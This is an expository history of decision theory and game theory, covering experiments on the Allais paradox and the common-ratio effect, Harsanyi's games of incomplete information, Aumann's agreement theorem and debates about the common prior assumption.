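McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024) argued in *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks* that random errors could produce the common-ratio effect. Dividing both chances by four also divides the gap between the two expected utilities by four, so any random errors affect the second choice more and pull its split toward 50:50. If 80% of people take the sure $3,000 but only 60% take the 25% chance of $3,000, noise alone could explain the change. The team therefore asked 900 people to name the sums that would make them indifferent between options, and found no systematic common-ratio preference.

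In reply, Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, argue that asking people to name sums is also a biased test unless they are indifferent to risk. They propose counting only experiments in which the majority switches sides, because errors that only pull a split toward 50:50 cannot cause such a switch. By this standard, 41% of the 143 experiments show the effect and 7% show its reverse. In the experiments by McGranaghan's team, 10% show the effect and 10% show its reverse.

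Defenders of expected utility can explain even a majority that switches by assuming that people make errors. Kahneman and Tversky's result would follow if 70% of people really preferred the $3,000 option both times but tossed a coin for the second choice, while the other 30% preferred the $4,000 option both times but mistakenly picked the $3,000 one a third of the time in the first choice only. But a theory that allows errors this freely is hard to refute. Echenique and Tserenjigmid simulated 10,000 experiments on people who followed prospect theory. A test that allowed such errors rejected expected utility in three of the experiments, while their own test rejected it in 9,727.

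McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences*, have since gone beyond the classic numbers, testing 2,102 people on 20 combinations of probabilities. Near the classic numbers they found both of Allais's effects. Over much of the rest, the common-ratio effect was modest and the Allais paradox reversed. People were also drawn to mixtures of two options, such as a 90% chance of $27 with a 9% chance of $35, which mixes $27 for certain with a 90% chance of $35. Under expected utility, a mixture can never be better than both its parts. The leading versions of prospect theory do not fit this combination of results either, so the experiments are clearer evidence against expected utility than for prospect theory, its best-known rival.

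### Risk or complexity

Oprea (2024), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, asked whether the patterns have anything to do with risk. Participants saw 100 boxes, of which, for example, 90 held $25 and 10 held nothing. A lottery paid the contents of one box drawn at random, while a "mirror" paid the average of all the boxes, here $22.50 for certain. Valuing a mirror at any other amount loses money, whatever a person's attitude to risk. Yet people undervalued this mirror and overvalued the one in which only ten boxes held $25. The fourfold pattern was 97% as strong in mirrors as in lotteries, and apparent loss aversion was 80% as strong. People whose valuations of mirrors were furthest from the average payoff also tended to be furthest from it with lotteries, with a correlation of 0.62. Oprea concluded that much of prospect theory describes mistakes people make when an object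 is hard to value.

Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025), in *Decisions Under Risk Are Decisions Under Complexity Comment*, pointed out that 75% of the participants made errors on comprehension questions. Among the rest, the median participant priced mirrors correctly and lotteries as prospect theory predicts. Simonsohn added on the blog Data Colada that 21% of participants priced a worse prospect above a better one at least once, against about 3% in earlier studies. Careless answers can also look like the fourfold pattern. Someone who picks prices at random between $0 and $25 will on average overvalue a 10% chance of $25 and undervalue a 90% chance.

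Oprea (2025) answered in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)* that the average price for mirrors, unlike the median, still shows the pattern among people who made no errors, and that the correlation also survives. Both sides can be right about these data, because a sizable minority erred in the same direction while the median person did not. This supports a narrower claim than the original, that difficulty causes some of the pattern. Experiments that replace the awkward pricing task with simple choices have not settled how much. Ferdinand Vieider found in 2023 that people chose almost identically between mirrors and between lotteries, while George Wu, one of Oprea's critics, found large differences.

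### Savage changes his mind

Expected utility may still be good advice, if people who break it would want to correct themselves. Savage did. When he first saw Allais's gambles, he chose A and D. He then pictured them as a draw from 100 numbered tickets:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | Nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
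| C | $1 million | $1 million | Nothing |
| D | Nothing | $5 million | Nothing |

If the number is 12 or more, A pays the same as B, and C the same as D. If it is 11 or less, A pays the same as C, and B the same as D. Savage decided that he still preferred A to B, so he should take C over D, and wrote that he had "corrected an error". He compared himself to a man who adds a radio to the order for a new car because the price hardly changes, then realizes that he would never pay that much for a radio if he already owned the car.

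Ellsberg reported, however, that Savage, when last tested on Ellsberg's urn, wanted to keep the choices that broke his own principle. He also reported that Marschak and Dalkey, who had both helped identify the independence axiom, broke it "cheerfully". In 1974 Paul Slovic and Tversky gave ordinary subjects both Savage's argument and Allais's, and most of those who had made Allais's choices kept them.

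Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck ran a more careful test in 2022. With money at stake, subjects said which of several rules, including independence, they wanted their choices to satisfy, and then chose between lotteries. When a choice broke a rule they had picked, Nielsen and Rehbeck showed them the conflict and let them change the choice, give up the rule or leave both alone. Many subjects wanted to follow the rules, and many revised their lottery choices to fit. This supports independence as advice, although an abstract statement of a rule does not show what people would give up by following it in a case like Allais's, and showing people an inconsistency puts some pressure on them to remove it.

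The American philosopher Lara Buchak holds that some people who keep Allais's choices are making no mistake. In Buchak's theory, an agent starts with the utility of the worst outcome and adds each possible gain in utility, multiplied by a function *r* of the chance of getting at least that much. Suppose *r*(*p*) = *p*², and nothing, $1 million and $5 million have utilities of 0, 1 and 2. Then A is worth 1 and B is worth 0.99² + 0.10² = 0.9901, while C is worth 0.11² = 0.0121 and D is worth 2 × 0.10² = 0.02, so the agent chooses A over B and D over C. The weights work much as they do in prospect theory, but Buchak takes them to express how far an agent is willing to give up security for the chance of something better, rather than misjudged probabilities. Buchak argues that people may reasonably differ on this, as they do on what they want.

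Johanna Thoma and Jonathan Weisberg objected that a million-dollar prize is itself a gamble, because the rest of the winner's life could still go well or badly. On one natural way of including that uncertainty, an agent who follows Buchak's theory no longer makes Allais's choices. In *Replies to Commentators* (2017), Buchak defends her theory against this objection and against the charge that others could exploit such agents with a set of bets.

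Another defense keeps the independence axiom and redescribes the outcomes. Getting nothing after turning down a guaranteed million is arguably worse than getting nothing when that was likely all along. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) formalizes this idea by letting an outcome include what the other option would have paid. The common-ratio choices then need not violate independence. As with the film set in Paris, the defender has to say in advance which differences between outcomes count.

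### Plans that come apart

The main argument that people should obey independence concerns choices made over time. Suppose Gail has the common-ratio preferences and holds a ticket with a 25% chance of paying $3,000. Before the draw, a trader offers to replace the $3,000 prize with an 80% chance of $4,000 for a $1 fee. Gail accepts because she prefers a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. If she wins the draw, the trader offers to exchange her 80% chance of $4,000 for a certain $3,000, for another $1, and she accepts again. She has then paid $2 to get back the prize she started with. If she loses the draw, she has paid $1 for nothing, so in either case she is worse off than if she had refused to trade.

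Gail could foresee this and refuse the first trade. Nobody can then take her money, but she keeps a ticket she likes less than the one she turned down, and she would pay someone to stop her from changing her mind later. She may also want to avoid learning the result of the draw before she chooses. The British statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that an agent who maximizes expected utility never expects to lose by looking at free information before deciding.

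Alternatively, she could make the first trade and refuse the second. The philosopher Edward McClennen defended this policy, which he called resolute choice. Critics ask why she should turn down $3,000 that she now prefers, merely because she had planned to. In 1989 the economist Mark Machina answered that a risk she has already run can still matter to her. He imagined a mother with one treat and two children, who would rather toss a coin than simply give it to either child. After the coin has chosen the daughter, the mother does not want to toss again, although she still has one treat and two children. Her preference depends on the earlier toss, and few people would call her irrational.

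The trader's scheme therefore assumes that only what can still happen matters. If that is true, and people care only about the final odds, then sticking to one's plans implies independence. Machina rejects the first assumption, while most of Kahneman and Tversky's subjects violated the second. In 1979 Kahneman and Tversky described a game like Gail's, with a 75% chance of ending at once, and had people choose before it began between $3,000 for certain and an 80% chance of $4,000 if they reached the second stage. The final odds were a 25% chance of $3,000 against a 20% chance of $4,000, but 78% took the $3,000. They ignored the first stage, so a trader who described the swap to them in this way would not have made even the first sale.

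## The slow spread of game theory, 1944–1990

By the mid-1950s most economists who worked on utility had accepted expected utility, despite Allais's objections. Economists were much slower to take up game theory, although every chapter of the 1944 book after the first is about games. Reviewers praised the book, mainly for its mathematics, and Marschak ended his review by saying that ten more like it would assure the progress of economics. Yet for about thirty years few economists used its theory of games, or Nash's.

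### Counting the lag

The economists best prepared to use the book worked at the Cowles Commission, where Marschak directed research from 1943 to 1948. Many had trained in mathematics, physics or statistics. Between 1944 and 1970 Cowles issued 1,059 papers in two series, and 101 of them cite the book. The early peak came in 1951–1953, when 30 of 192 papers cited it. These figures overstate the interest in games, because citations rose sharply only after the second edition added the proof of the expected-utility theorem in 1947, and Cowles did little work on games until after Shubik joined its staff in 1958.

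The founding papers were also rarely cited. Giocoli reports that between 1966 and 1983 Nash's one-page 1950 paper drew 63 citations and von Neumann's 1928 paper drew 50, or about three a year each. Citation counts miss some uses of this work. Graciani (2023) points out in *Adding a “Non-” in Cooperative Game Theory*, a history of the subject's textbooks, that Guillermo Owen's 1968 textbook reproduces Nash's existence proof without citing him.

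Graciani also measured the share of journal articles on duopoly and oligopoly (markets with two or a few sellers) that mention the word "game". The share rose in the late 1950s and again after 1965, then partly fell back before climbing steeply in the early 1980s. In *Eponymy and Obliteration by Incorporation*, McCain (2011) collected almost 5,300 publications from 1950 to 2008 that cite Nash's papers or use the phrase "Nash equilibrium". Half of them date from 2002 or later. Giocoli treats David Kreps's *A Course in Microeconomic Theory*, published in 1990, as the landmark for game theory's arrival in the standard textbooks.

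Whether game theory spread slowly depends on what it is compared with. Shubik chose the work of Antoine Augustin Cournot, the French economist whose 1838 analysis of competition between two sellers went unread for decades. By that standard, he wrote, the striking thing about game theory's influence was "how much and how fast" it grew.

### Why expected utility went first

Expected utility solved a problem economists already had. The debates of the 1930s had led them to give up the measurable utility they needed to study risk, and the theorem restored it by deriving it from preferences, which they already used. Game theory required them to start a new subject. Doehne and Herfeld, in *The Diffusion of Scientific Innovations*, argue that scientists must elaborate a new idea and translate it into a field's own terms before that field can apply it. Expected utility needed much less translation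 than game theory did.

It also had a champion in Marschak, who had written about Bernoulli's averaging in the 1930s. As director, he circulated his drafts on the axioms and asked colleagues to criticize them. Some of this exchange shows in the acknowledgments of Cowles papers. Between 1944 and 1955 Marschak wrote or co-wrote 53 papers, 13 of which cite the 1944 book, and thanked people by name 61 times. He directed 27 of those thanks to members of a group of 21 that included Savage and the economists Kenneth Arrow, Gérard Debreu and Herbert Simon, and 22 of the 27 are in papers that cite the book. No Cowles author thanked Nash in those years.

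Marschak invited von Neumann to lecture on games in May 1945, and early in 1949 Cowles held nine seminars on subjects from *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. Marschak's own talk, on measurable utility, was the one that caught the audience's attention. Cowles also mostly neglected games under his successor, Tjalling Koopmans, who cared more about linear programming and the allocation of resources. The director's taste therefore helps explain why expected utility did well at Cowles, but it is a poor explanation for the neglect of game theory.

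### Mathematics, money and coalitions

Most economists of the 1940s knew calculus but little of the set theory and topology that game theory required. Shubik found Princeton's economics department bored by the subject. Its best-known member, Jacob Viner, liked to say that a theory unable to solve chess could hardly help with economic life, which is far more complicated. Princeton University Press had asked for a $4,000 subsidy before it would print *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*.

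Difficulty cannot explain why game theory spread slowly at the Cowles Commission, though. In 1954 Arrow and Debreu used Nash's equilibrium to prove that an economy of competitive markets has an equilibrium. Some of the most mathematical economists of the day thus understood Nash's idea, but they applied it to markets in which no firm has to think about its rivals.

Giocoli argues that Nash's equilibrium was neglected because economists since the 1930s had wanted to know how a market gets to equilibrium, and Nash's published papers did not explain this. The British game theorist Ken Binmore holds nearly the opposite view. Economists had long attacked Cournot's theory because its firms adjust to each other short-sightedly, so Binmore thinks Nash attracted them by letting them discuss equilibrium without describing any adjustment. Giocoli reasonably replies that this does not fit the decades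 of neglect. But his own account does not easily fit the adoption of Nash's equilibrium around 1980, when nobody had yet explained how players reach it. He has to add that economists had stopped insisting on an answer. Arrow and Debreu's equilibrium also lacked such an explanation, yet it was popular with mathematical economists from the start. The missing account of learning probably put off specialists in oligopoly, who in those years preferred field studies to theorems, more than anyone else.

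Much of the money for game theory came from the military. According to Takami (2019), in *The Role of the Cowles Commission and RAND Corporation*, RAND began as a research department of the Douglas Aircraft company, working for the Air Force, and became independent in 1948. Von Neumann did much to set its agenda, and Albert Tucker and his students, including Nash, worked there. The Air Force hoped for help with strategy, so RAND studied duels and other two-person games. Most of the first game theory textbooks came from RAND and also emphasized these games. Because linear programming solves two-person zero-sum games, operations research textbooks for years treated linear programming and game theory as one subject and gave games only a perfunctory chapter. Shubik thinks this link may have hindered the understanding of game theory as a whole. Economists mostly study dealings that benefit both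 sides, so they found little they could use in this work. Weintraub (2017), in *Game theory and cold war rationality*, reviews histories of this period and doubts that linear accounts of scientific progress hold up, given how many accidents of time, place and person were involved.

When mathematicians turned to games with many players in the 1960s, they studied coalitions rather than Nash's equilibrium. Von Neumann had told Shubik on a train in 1952 that he did not much like Nash's solution and that a cooperative theory made more social sense. Graciani adds a professional motive. Nash had settled the existence question for his equilibrium in a page, but nobody knew whether every game had a stable set until Lucas's example of 1967, so coalitions gave mathematicians more theorems to prove. Owen's textbook gives games of many players without coalitions roughly one page. In 1970 Anatol Rapoport,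 another textbook writer, rewrote the prisoner's dilemma as a three-person game about forming coalitions. This is good evidence about why theorists neglected Nash's equilibrium, but weaker evidence about economists, who cited Nash's 1951 paper more than mathematicians did in the 1960s.

### A guide to action?

In 1957 the mathematical psychologist Duncan Luce and the statistician Howard Raiffa published *Games and Decisions*, the most important early textbook written outside RAND. They concluded that Nash's equilibrium "does not serve in general as a guide to action". Many games have several equilibria, and the theory gave players no reason to aim for one rather than another. Luce and Raiffa also noted that listing everyone's complete strategies in a table hides what players learn during play. They tried to extend the theory to players who are unsure what game they are in, but their method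 was complicated and led to no further progress.

Standard game theory assumed away differences in what players know, which mattered to economists because much of business depends on them. A borrower knows more than the bank about the risk of default, and a firm knows its own costs better than its competitors do. In 1967–68 the Hungarian-born economist John Harsanyi found a workable way to include such differences, by treating each player's private information as the result of a chance move.

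### Hawks and doves

Biologists used equilibrium successfully without any of this. In 1973 the British biologist John Maynard Smith and the American George Price published *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, a paper on why animals with dangerous horns or teeth so often settle disputes by display or harmless pushing. A common explanation, that restraint is good for the species, is inadequate because an animal that gains by fighting harder will leave more offspring, and its habits will spread whatever their effect on the species.

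Maynard Smith and Price looked for a way of behaving that, once common, no rare alternative can displace. Let E(*I*, *J*) be the average gain in offspring to an animal that behaves in way *I* against one that behaves in way *J*. Then *I* is an evolutionarily stable strategy if, for every alternative *J*, one of these conditions holds:

- E(*I*, *I*) > E(*J*, *I*), so the newcomer does worse against the residents than they do against each other.
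- E(*I*, *I*) = E(*J*, *I*) and E(*I*, *J*) > E(*J*, *J*), so the newcomer matches the residents at first, but does worse than they do whenever it meets its own kind.

Any strategy that passes this test is also a best reply to itself, and therefore a Nash equilibrium when everyone uses it.

In the usual textbook version, two animals meet over food worth 2 extra offspring. Hawks fight until one is injured, which costs the loser 10. Doves display, and run if attacked. Two hawks average (2 − 10)/2 = −4 each, and two doves average 1. A hawk takes the full 2 from a dove, which gets nothing. If a fraction *h* of the animals are hawks, a hawk averages 2 − 6*h* and a dove 1 − *h*, and these are equal when *h* is one fifth. Every animal then averages 0.8. They would average 1 if all were doves, but a single hawk among them would get 2, so hawks would spread.

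Natural selection does here what learning does in Nash's mass-action interpretation, so biologists had the process that economists found missing. Biologists readily accepted the idea, which gives Giocoli's argument some support. The support is limited because economists accepted it only a few years later, without any such process.

### Price wars

*Three alternative (?) stories on the late 20th-century rise of game theory* (Giocoli 2008) dates the change in economics to the last third of the 1970s. Part of the change was theoretical. Reinhard Selten, a German economist, had shown in 1965 how to discard equilibria that rest on threats nobody would carry out, and by the mid-1970s theorists were combining his work with Harsanyi's. The change also involved an argument about antitrust law.

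Lawyers had long suspected large firms of selling at a loss to ruin smaller ones. In 1958 the economist John McGee, whose work became a staple of the free-market Chicago school, argued that this rarely pays. The victim can borrow to survive the price war, and buying it out would often be cheaper. Selten unintentionally gave the skeptics an even stronger argument. Suppose a chain store faces one possible rival in each of twenty towns, in sequence. A rival that enters gains 1 if the chain shares the market and loses 1 if the chain starts a price war. In each town, the chain makes 2 if no rival enters, makes nothing if it shares the market, and loses 1 if it starts a price war. In the last town a price war has no later benefit, so the chain shares. By the backward reasoning that Nash applied to the hundred rounds at RAND, it also shares in every earlier town, so all twenty rivals enter. Selten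 published this in 1978 and called it a paradox because he thought a sensible chain would fight early on to build a reputation.

In 1982 Kreps and Robert Wilson, both at Stanford's business school, showed that Selten's hunch is right if rivals are even slightly unsure about the chain's profits. Suppose the rivals think there is a 1% chance that the chain is so efficient that it profits even from very low prices. An ordinary chain now has a reason to fight, since rivals may take it for the efficient kind. With the payoffs above, the last rival stays out only if it thinks that chance is above a half. The rival before it needs only a quarter, because an ordinary chain will sometimes fight at that stage to protect its reputation. The threshold halves with each earlier town. With seven towns to go it is 1/128, which is less than 1%, so the first fourteen rivals never enter.

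McGee's reasoning thus holds when everyone knows everything, but can fail otherwise. This did not change the courts' view, and in 1986 the US Supreme Court wrote that predatory pricing schemes are "rarely tried, and even more rarely successful". Academic economists, however, came to use game theory as their usual way to study competition between a few firms.

### Contracts, insurance and used cars

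Economists had also begun to study markets in which one side knows more than the other. George Akerlof analyzed the used-car market in 1970, Michael Spence the job market in 1973, and Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz the insurance market in 1976. The game theorist Roger Myerson later observed that all of these are games of Harsanyi's kind, so economists could apply a result from one to another.

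A related group worked on mechanisms, which are sets of rules designed so that self-interested play produces a desired result. Leonid Hurwicz had posed the problem in 1960. Between 1977 and 1979, several researchers independently proved versions of the revelation principle for games with private information. According to this principle, for any set of rules and any equilibrium of the resulting game, a mediator can produce the same outcome by asking people for their private information, in such a way that nobody gains by lying. An economist looking for the best contract or tax therefore need only consider schemes that give people no reason to lie. Kreps's 1990 textbook ends with this principle.

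Theorems of the 1970s had shown that the general theory of competitive markets places very few restrictions on total demand, and Giocoli mentions a suggestion that gifted mathematical economists left that field for game theory. Wilson had learned from Raiffa at Harvard Business School to follow Savage in treating uncertainty with subjective probabilities. Giocoli wonders whether business schools, rather than economics departments, prepared economists for Harsanyi's work.

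### What the dates can settle

The antitrust dispute, the theory of mechanisms and the work on Harsanyi's games all gathered speed within a few years, and Giocoli concedes that chronology cannot show which mattered most. It does help explain why economists neglected game theory earlier. They lacked a method for handling private information until 1968, which can account for the neglect before then, but most took little interest in the method for about another decade. Nash's equilibrium was not enough to end the neglect either. James Friedman's *Oligopoly and the Theory of Games* applied it to competing firms in 1977, with little need for private information. Three years later, Andrew Schotter and Gerhard Schwödiauer judged in a survey that game theory had done little more for the study of oligopoly than generalize Cournot and his successors.

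The models of price wars offered a new explanation of conduct that was irrational under the leading theory, and they did so during an existing dispute among economists. Expected utility had spread in much the same way thirty years earlier. This combination looks like the best single explanation of when game theory spread, but the evidence is only a handful of cases. Giocoli suggests searching journal databases to weigh the causes, and Graciani's count of oligopoly papers is a start. But it records only whether an article contains the word "game", so a Cournot model from 1965 counts the same as a reputation model from 1985.

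## Players who do not know each other's payoffs, 1967–1985

Nash's theory assumes that players know each other's payoffs. Two ferry companies competing on price usually don't, because neither has seen the other's accounts. In the 1960s John Harsanyi found a way to analyze such games, and economists' models of price wars, contracts and insurance depend on his method.

### Beliefs about beliefs

The price a ferry company should charge depends on what it believes about its rival's costs, since those costs affect the rival's price. The rival's price also depends on what the rival believes about the first company's costs, so the first company needs a belief about that belief, then a belief about what the rival thinks the first company believes, and so on without end. The first belief is a set of probabilities, one for each level of costs the rival might have. The next is a set of probabilities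 over the rival's possible sets of probabilities, and each further level is more unwieldy. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, blamed this regress for the lack of progress on games in which players do not know each other's payoffs.

Holmes and Moriarty escaped their regress by choosing at random. That does not help the ferry companies, because they are uncertain about facts as well as choices.

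### Chance deals the types

A poker player does not know the opponents' cards but does know the deck, and von Neumann's theory could already handle poker. Harsanyi's solution was to treat a company's costs as if they were a hand of cards. It has four steps:

1. Combine everything a player knows privately into one description, called the player's type. It covers the player's own payoffs and beliefs about the other players.
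2. Add an opening move in which chance draws a type for every player. All the players know the probabilities of the draw, which economists now call the common prior.
3. Tell each player only their own type. From this and the common prior, the player calculates how likely the other players' types are.
4. Find a Nash equilibrium of this larger game, in which a strategy names an action for every type the player might have been.

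The result is a Bayesian equilibrium, in which each type's action is a best reply, on average, given what that type believes. Nash's methods apply because the players know all the rules of the larger game and are uncertain only about how the draw turned out.

The method also covers other kinds of ignorance by turning them into uncertainty about payoffs. If a general does not know whether the enemy has a certain weapon, the model can include the weapon among the enemy's options in every case, but give the types of enemy that lack it a disastrous payoff for using it.

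Harsanyi suggested thinking of each player, such as a company with particular costs, as if it had been picked from a population of possible players by a process that looks random to an observer who knows only what all the players know. Reinhard Selten proposed to him instead that every type be treated as a separate player, who chooses an action in advance and takes part only if chance selects that type.

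### A newcomer on the ferry route

Suppose an established ferry company is deciding whether to buy a second ship, while a newcomer is deciding whether to enter its route. Each must choose without seeing the other's decision. The newcomer gains 1 by entering if the company does not buy the ship, loses 1 if it does, and gets 0 by staying out. The company may be efficient or inefficient, and only the company knows which. The table shows the company's profit after paying for the second ship if it buys one.

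| | Newcomer enters | Newcomer stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Efficient company buys | 3 | 7 |
| Efficient company does not buy | 4 | 6 |
| Inefficient company buys | 1 | 5 |
| Inefficient company does not buy | 4 | 6 |

An inefficient company should never buy. If the newcomer enters with probability *e*, an efficient company averages 7 − 4*e* by buying and 6 − 2*e* by not buying, so it should buy only if *e* is below one half.

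Suppose the common prior gives a 40% chance that the company is efficient. Even if an efficient company always buys, the newcomer earns 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average by entering, so it enters. An efficient company expects this and does not buy. This is the only Bayesian equilibrium, and both types of company earn 4 in it.

If the newcomer knew that the company was efficient, there would also be an equilibrium in which the company buys, the newcomer stays out, and the company earns 7. An efficient company can therefore earn 3 less because the newcomer does not know that it is efficient. Such a company would like to prove its efficiency, and economists study this problem as signaling.

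If the company has a 60% chance of being efficient, and would buy if it were, the newcomer averages −0.2 by entering. There is then an equilibrium in which the newcomer stays out, and even an inefficient company earns 6 because the newcomer fears it may be efficient. The equilibrium in which the newcomer enters and neither type buys also remains.

Many economic problems have this form. In an auction, for example, a bidder's type can be the object's value to that bidder. The *Award ceremony speech* for the 1994 Nobel Prize in economics, which Harsanyi shared with Nash and Selten, mentions a government that wants to deregulate a firm whose costs only its managers know.

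### The disarmament contract

Arms negotiators face the same difficulty, since neither side knows exactly what weapons the other has or what it would give up to avoid a war. From 1966 to 1968 Harsanyi and other game theorists advised the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency through Mathematica, a Princeton consulting group whose principals included Morgenstern and Harold Kuhn. In Mathematica's 1967 report, *Game Theoretical Aspects of Gradual Disarmament*, Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler studied repeated games in which one side knows more than the other. If the better-informed side acts on its secret in early rounds, it may reveal the secret to its opponent, who can then use it in later rounds.

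The agency did not prompt Harsanyi's main idea. He had presented a first version of the paper at Princeton in April 1965, and credits the National Science Foundation and the Ford Foundation for support. But he was still revising it in 1967, and he thanks Aumann, Maschler and Selten for discussions that improved it.

### Types that contain every belief

In Harsanyi's model, a type includes beliefs about the other players' types, so the model still contains the endless beliefs about beliefs. They no longer have to be listed because they follow from the common prior.

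Suppose there is a 60% chance that the newcomer has secretly seen the ferry company's accounts, whatever they contain, and a 40% chance that the company is efficient. The draw then has four possible results:

| | Newcomer has seen the accounts | Newcomer has not |
|---|---|---|
| Company is efficient | 24% | 16% |
| Company is inefficient | 36% | 24% |

A newcomer who has not seen the accounts thinks there is a 40% chance that the company is efficient. An efficient company thinks there is a 60% chance that the newcomer is certain of its efficiency, and a 40% chance that the newcomer thinks it only 40% likely. The uninformed newcomer can work out that an efficient company would think this, and anyone can calculate further beliefs about beliefs, to any level, from four numbers.

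The extra uncertainty also creates an equilibrium in which an efficient company buys the ship and a newcomer who knows it is efficient stays out. An uninformed newcomer still enters, but an efficient company faces one only 40% of the time, which is rare enough to make buying worthwhile. An efficient company averages 5.4 in this equilibrium, so it gains from the chance that someone has spied on it.

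Mertens and Zamir (1985), in *Formulation of Bayesian analysis for games with incomplete information*, proved that types can represent every possible series of beliefs, which Harsanyi had not shown. A player's first-level belief gives probabilities to the possible payoffs, and the second-level belief gives probabilities to combinations of payoffs and other players' first-level beliefs. Each further level adds the other players' beliefs at the level below. A player's levels must agree with one another, so if the first-level belief puts the chance of high costs at 40%, the second-level belief must imply 40% too. Players must also take it for granted that everyone's beliefs agree in this way.

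Under these conditions, a player's endless list of beliefs determines a single probability distribution over the payoffs and the other players' endless lists. The list is therefore a type in Harsanyi's sense, and no further level needs to be added. Mertens and Zamir also showed that a game with finitely many states can approximate any game of this kind. Their proof needed topological assumptions about when two beliefs count as close. In *Topology-Free Typology of Beliefs*, Heifetz and Samet (1998) proved without such assumptions that a space of all possible types exists.

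Using types therefore loses almost no generality, but assuming a common prior loses a great deal. Suppose neither ferry company has any private information about next summer's weather, and both know that one thinks a good summer 70% likely and the other 40%. Types can represent these beliefs, but no common prior can produce them. Harsanyi called such games "inconsistent". He thought people who had always had the same information had no rational basis for different probabilities. Most economists adopted the common prior along with his method.

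### Agreeing to disagree

Aumann (1976) showed in *Agreeing to Disagree* how strong the assumption of a common prior is. He proved that if two people have the same prior, and their current probabilities for some event are common knowledge (both know them, each knows that the other does, and so on), then those probabilities are equal, even if the two have quite different information.

To prove this, let *P* be the smallest event that is common knowledge. Each of the first person's possible pieces of information within *P* must lead to the same probability, *q*₁, because otherwise *q*₁ would not be common knowledge. The probability of the event given *P* is an average of these equal numbers, so it is *q*₁. By the same argument it is also *q*₂, the second person's probability, so *q*₁ and *q*₂ are equal.

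Two people who start with the same probabilities can know each other's revised probabilities and still disagree. Suppose a number from 1 to 4 is drawn at random, and Hugo and Iris each estimate the probability that it is either 1 or 4. Hugo learns only whether the number is above 2, and Iris learns only whether it is 4. If the number is 1, Hugo's probability is 1/2, and Iris's is 1/3 because she has ruled out only 4. Each can work out the other's probability, but Iris doesn't know that Hugo can work out hers. For all she knows, the number is 3. Hugo would then think it might be 4, in which case Iris would be certain, so he could not work out her probability.

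The disagreement ends if they talk. When Iris announces 1/3, she reveals that the number is not 4. Hugo already knew this, but Iris did not know that he did. If the number were 3, her announcement would have made him sure the answer was no. So when he repeats 1/2, Iris rules out 3 and moves to 1/2 too.

In Aumann's example, two people know nothing about how a coin is biased, and each has seen one toss. The one who saw heads puts the chance of heads next time at 2/3, and the one who saw tails puts it at 1/3. Once they exchange these figures, each can infer what the other saw, and both settle on 1/2. If neither knows how many tosses the other has seen, one exchange may not be enough, but under the theorem they will keep revising until they agree.

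Aumann admitted that people who respect each other's opinions often "disagree heartily" about probabilities, and that this might count against Harsanyi's view. He did not think this evidence conclusive, because each person may suspect the other of the systematic biases that Tversky and Kahneman had described two years earlier.

### Why anyone trades shares

In 1982 the economists Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey applied the same reasoning to markets. Suppose Hugo sells Iris a share only because each expects to profit at the other's expense, and this is common knowledge. Then Iris's expected profit, averaged over everything that might be true given what is common knowledge, is positive, and so is Hugo's. But they share a prior, and one person's profit is the other's loss, so the two averages must add up to zero. The trade therefore cannot happen. Iris should treat Hugo's willingness to sell as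 evidence about what he knows.

People can still trade to share risk. Caius can insure his cargo, because he and the insurer both gain from the contract even if they agree about the chance of shipwreck. Milgrom and Stokey's no-trade theorem applies when people have already made all the useful trades of this kind, and it implies that new private information gives them no reason to trade again.

Much stock market trading looks like speculation between people who disagree. According to *Events Concerning Knowledge*, researchers who want to model such speculation usually start by conceding that the theorem rules it out, then "spoil" the standard model in some way to allow it. The most direct way is to drop the assumption of a common prior, but many economists have resisted doing so.

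### Personal tastes and shared probabilities

Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asked why economists let utilities differ from person to person but insist that probabilities do not, when Savage derived both from each person's own choices. One defense often given for the common prior assumption is that without it an economist could explain anything by assuming the right differences in beliefs. Hédoin (2016), in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory*, answers that an economist could equally explain anything by assuming the right differences in tastes. Models without the assumption can still make predictions, as *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* sets out to show.

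Faruk Gul's objection to Aumann's *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (1987) concerned what the common prior means. In a correlated equilibrium, players may base their choices on related signals. Suppose Hugo and Iris must each give way or insist. If both give way, each gets 4. If only one insists, the one who insists gets 5 and the other gets 1. If both insist, they get nothing. A mediator picks one of the three outcomes in which somebody gives way, with equal chances, and privately tells each player what to do. If the mediator tells Iris to insist, she knows that Hugo will give way, so she should obey. If the mediator tells her to give way, Hugo is equally likely to do either, and both of her options average 2.5. Neither player gains by disobeying, and each averages 3⅓, compared with 2.5 in the game's mixed equilibrium.

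Aumann proved that rational players with a common prior over everything, including their own choices, will play a correlated equilibrium even without a mediator. He concluded that anyone who accepts Savage's approach to probability must accept equilibrium. In *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View* (reprinted 2023), Gul replied that the prior could mean two things, neither of which supports this conclusion. If the prior describes what the players believed at some earlier time, Savage's theory doesn't require them to have agreed then, or to have had probabilities for their own future choices. If there was no earlier time, the prior is only a way of writing down the players' present beliefs about each other, and it is unclear what assuming a common one implies about the players.

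Aumann answered in 1998 that the earlier stage can be hypothetical. He assumed that players with the same information have the same probabilities and revise them by the usual rules, and he proved that they then have a common prior. Hédoin calls this defense a tautology, which seems right, because Morris and Gul were disputing the first assumption. Aumann also wrote that there was "no evidence or even argument" that people could knowingly hold different priors. Hédoin points to sports betting as evidence, although bettors may just enjoy betting or think their opponents are fools.

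A better answer to Gul's question about meaning is that the common prior assumption rules out certain bets, so it has content even without an earlier stage. Bonanno and Nehring (1996), in *How to Make Sense of the Common Prior Assumption Under Incomplete Information*, defined versions of the assumption using only the players' present beliefs. Other theorists proved a converse to the no-trade theorem. If there are finitely many states and no common prior could have produced two players' beliefs, then some bet exists that both expect to win in every state. Whether rational people must satisfy the assumption is a separate question.

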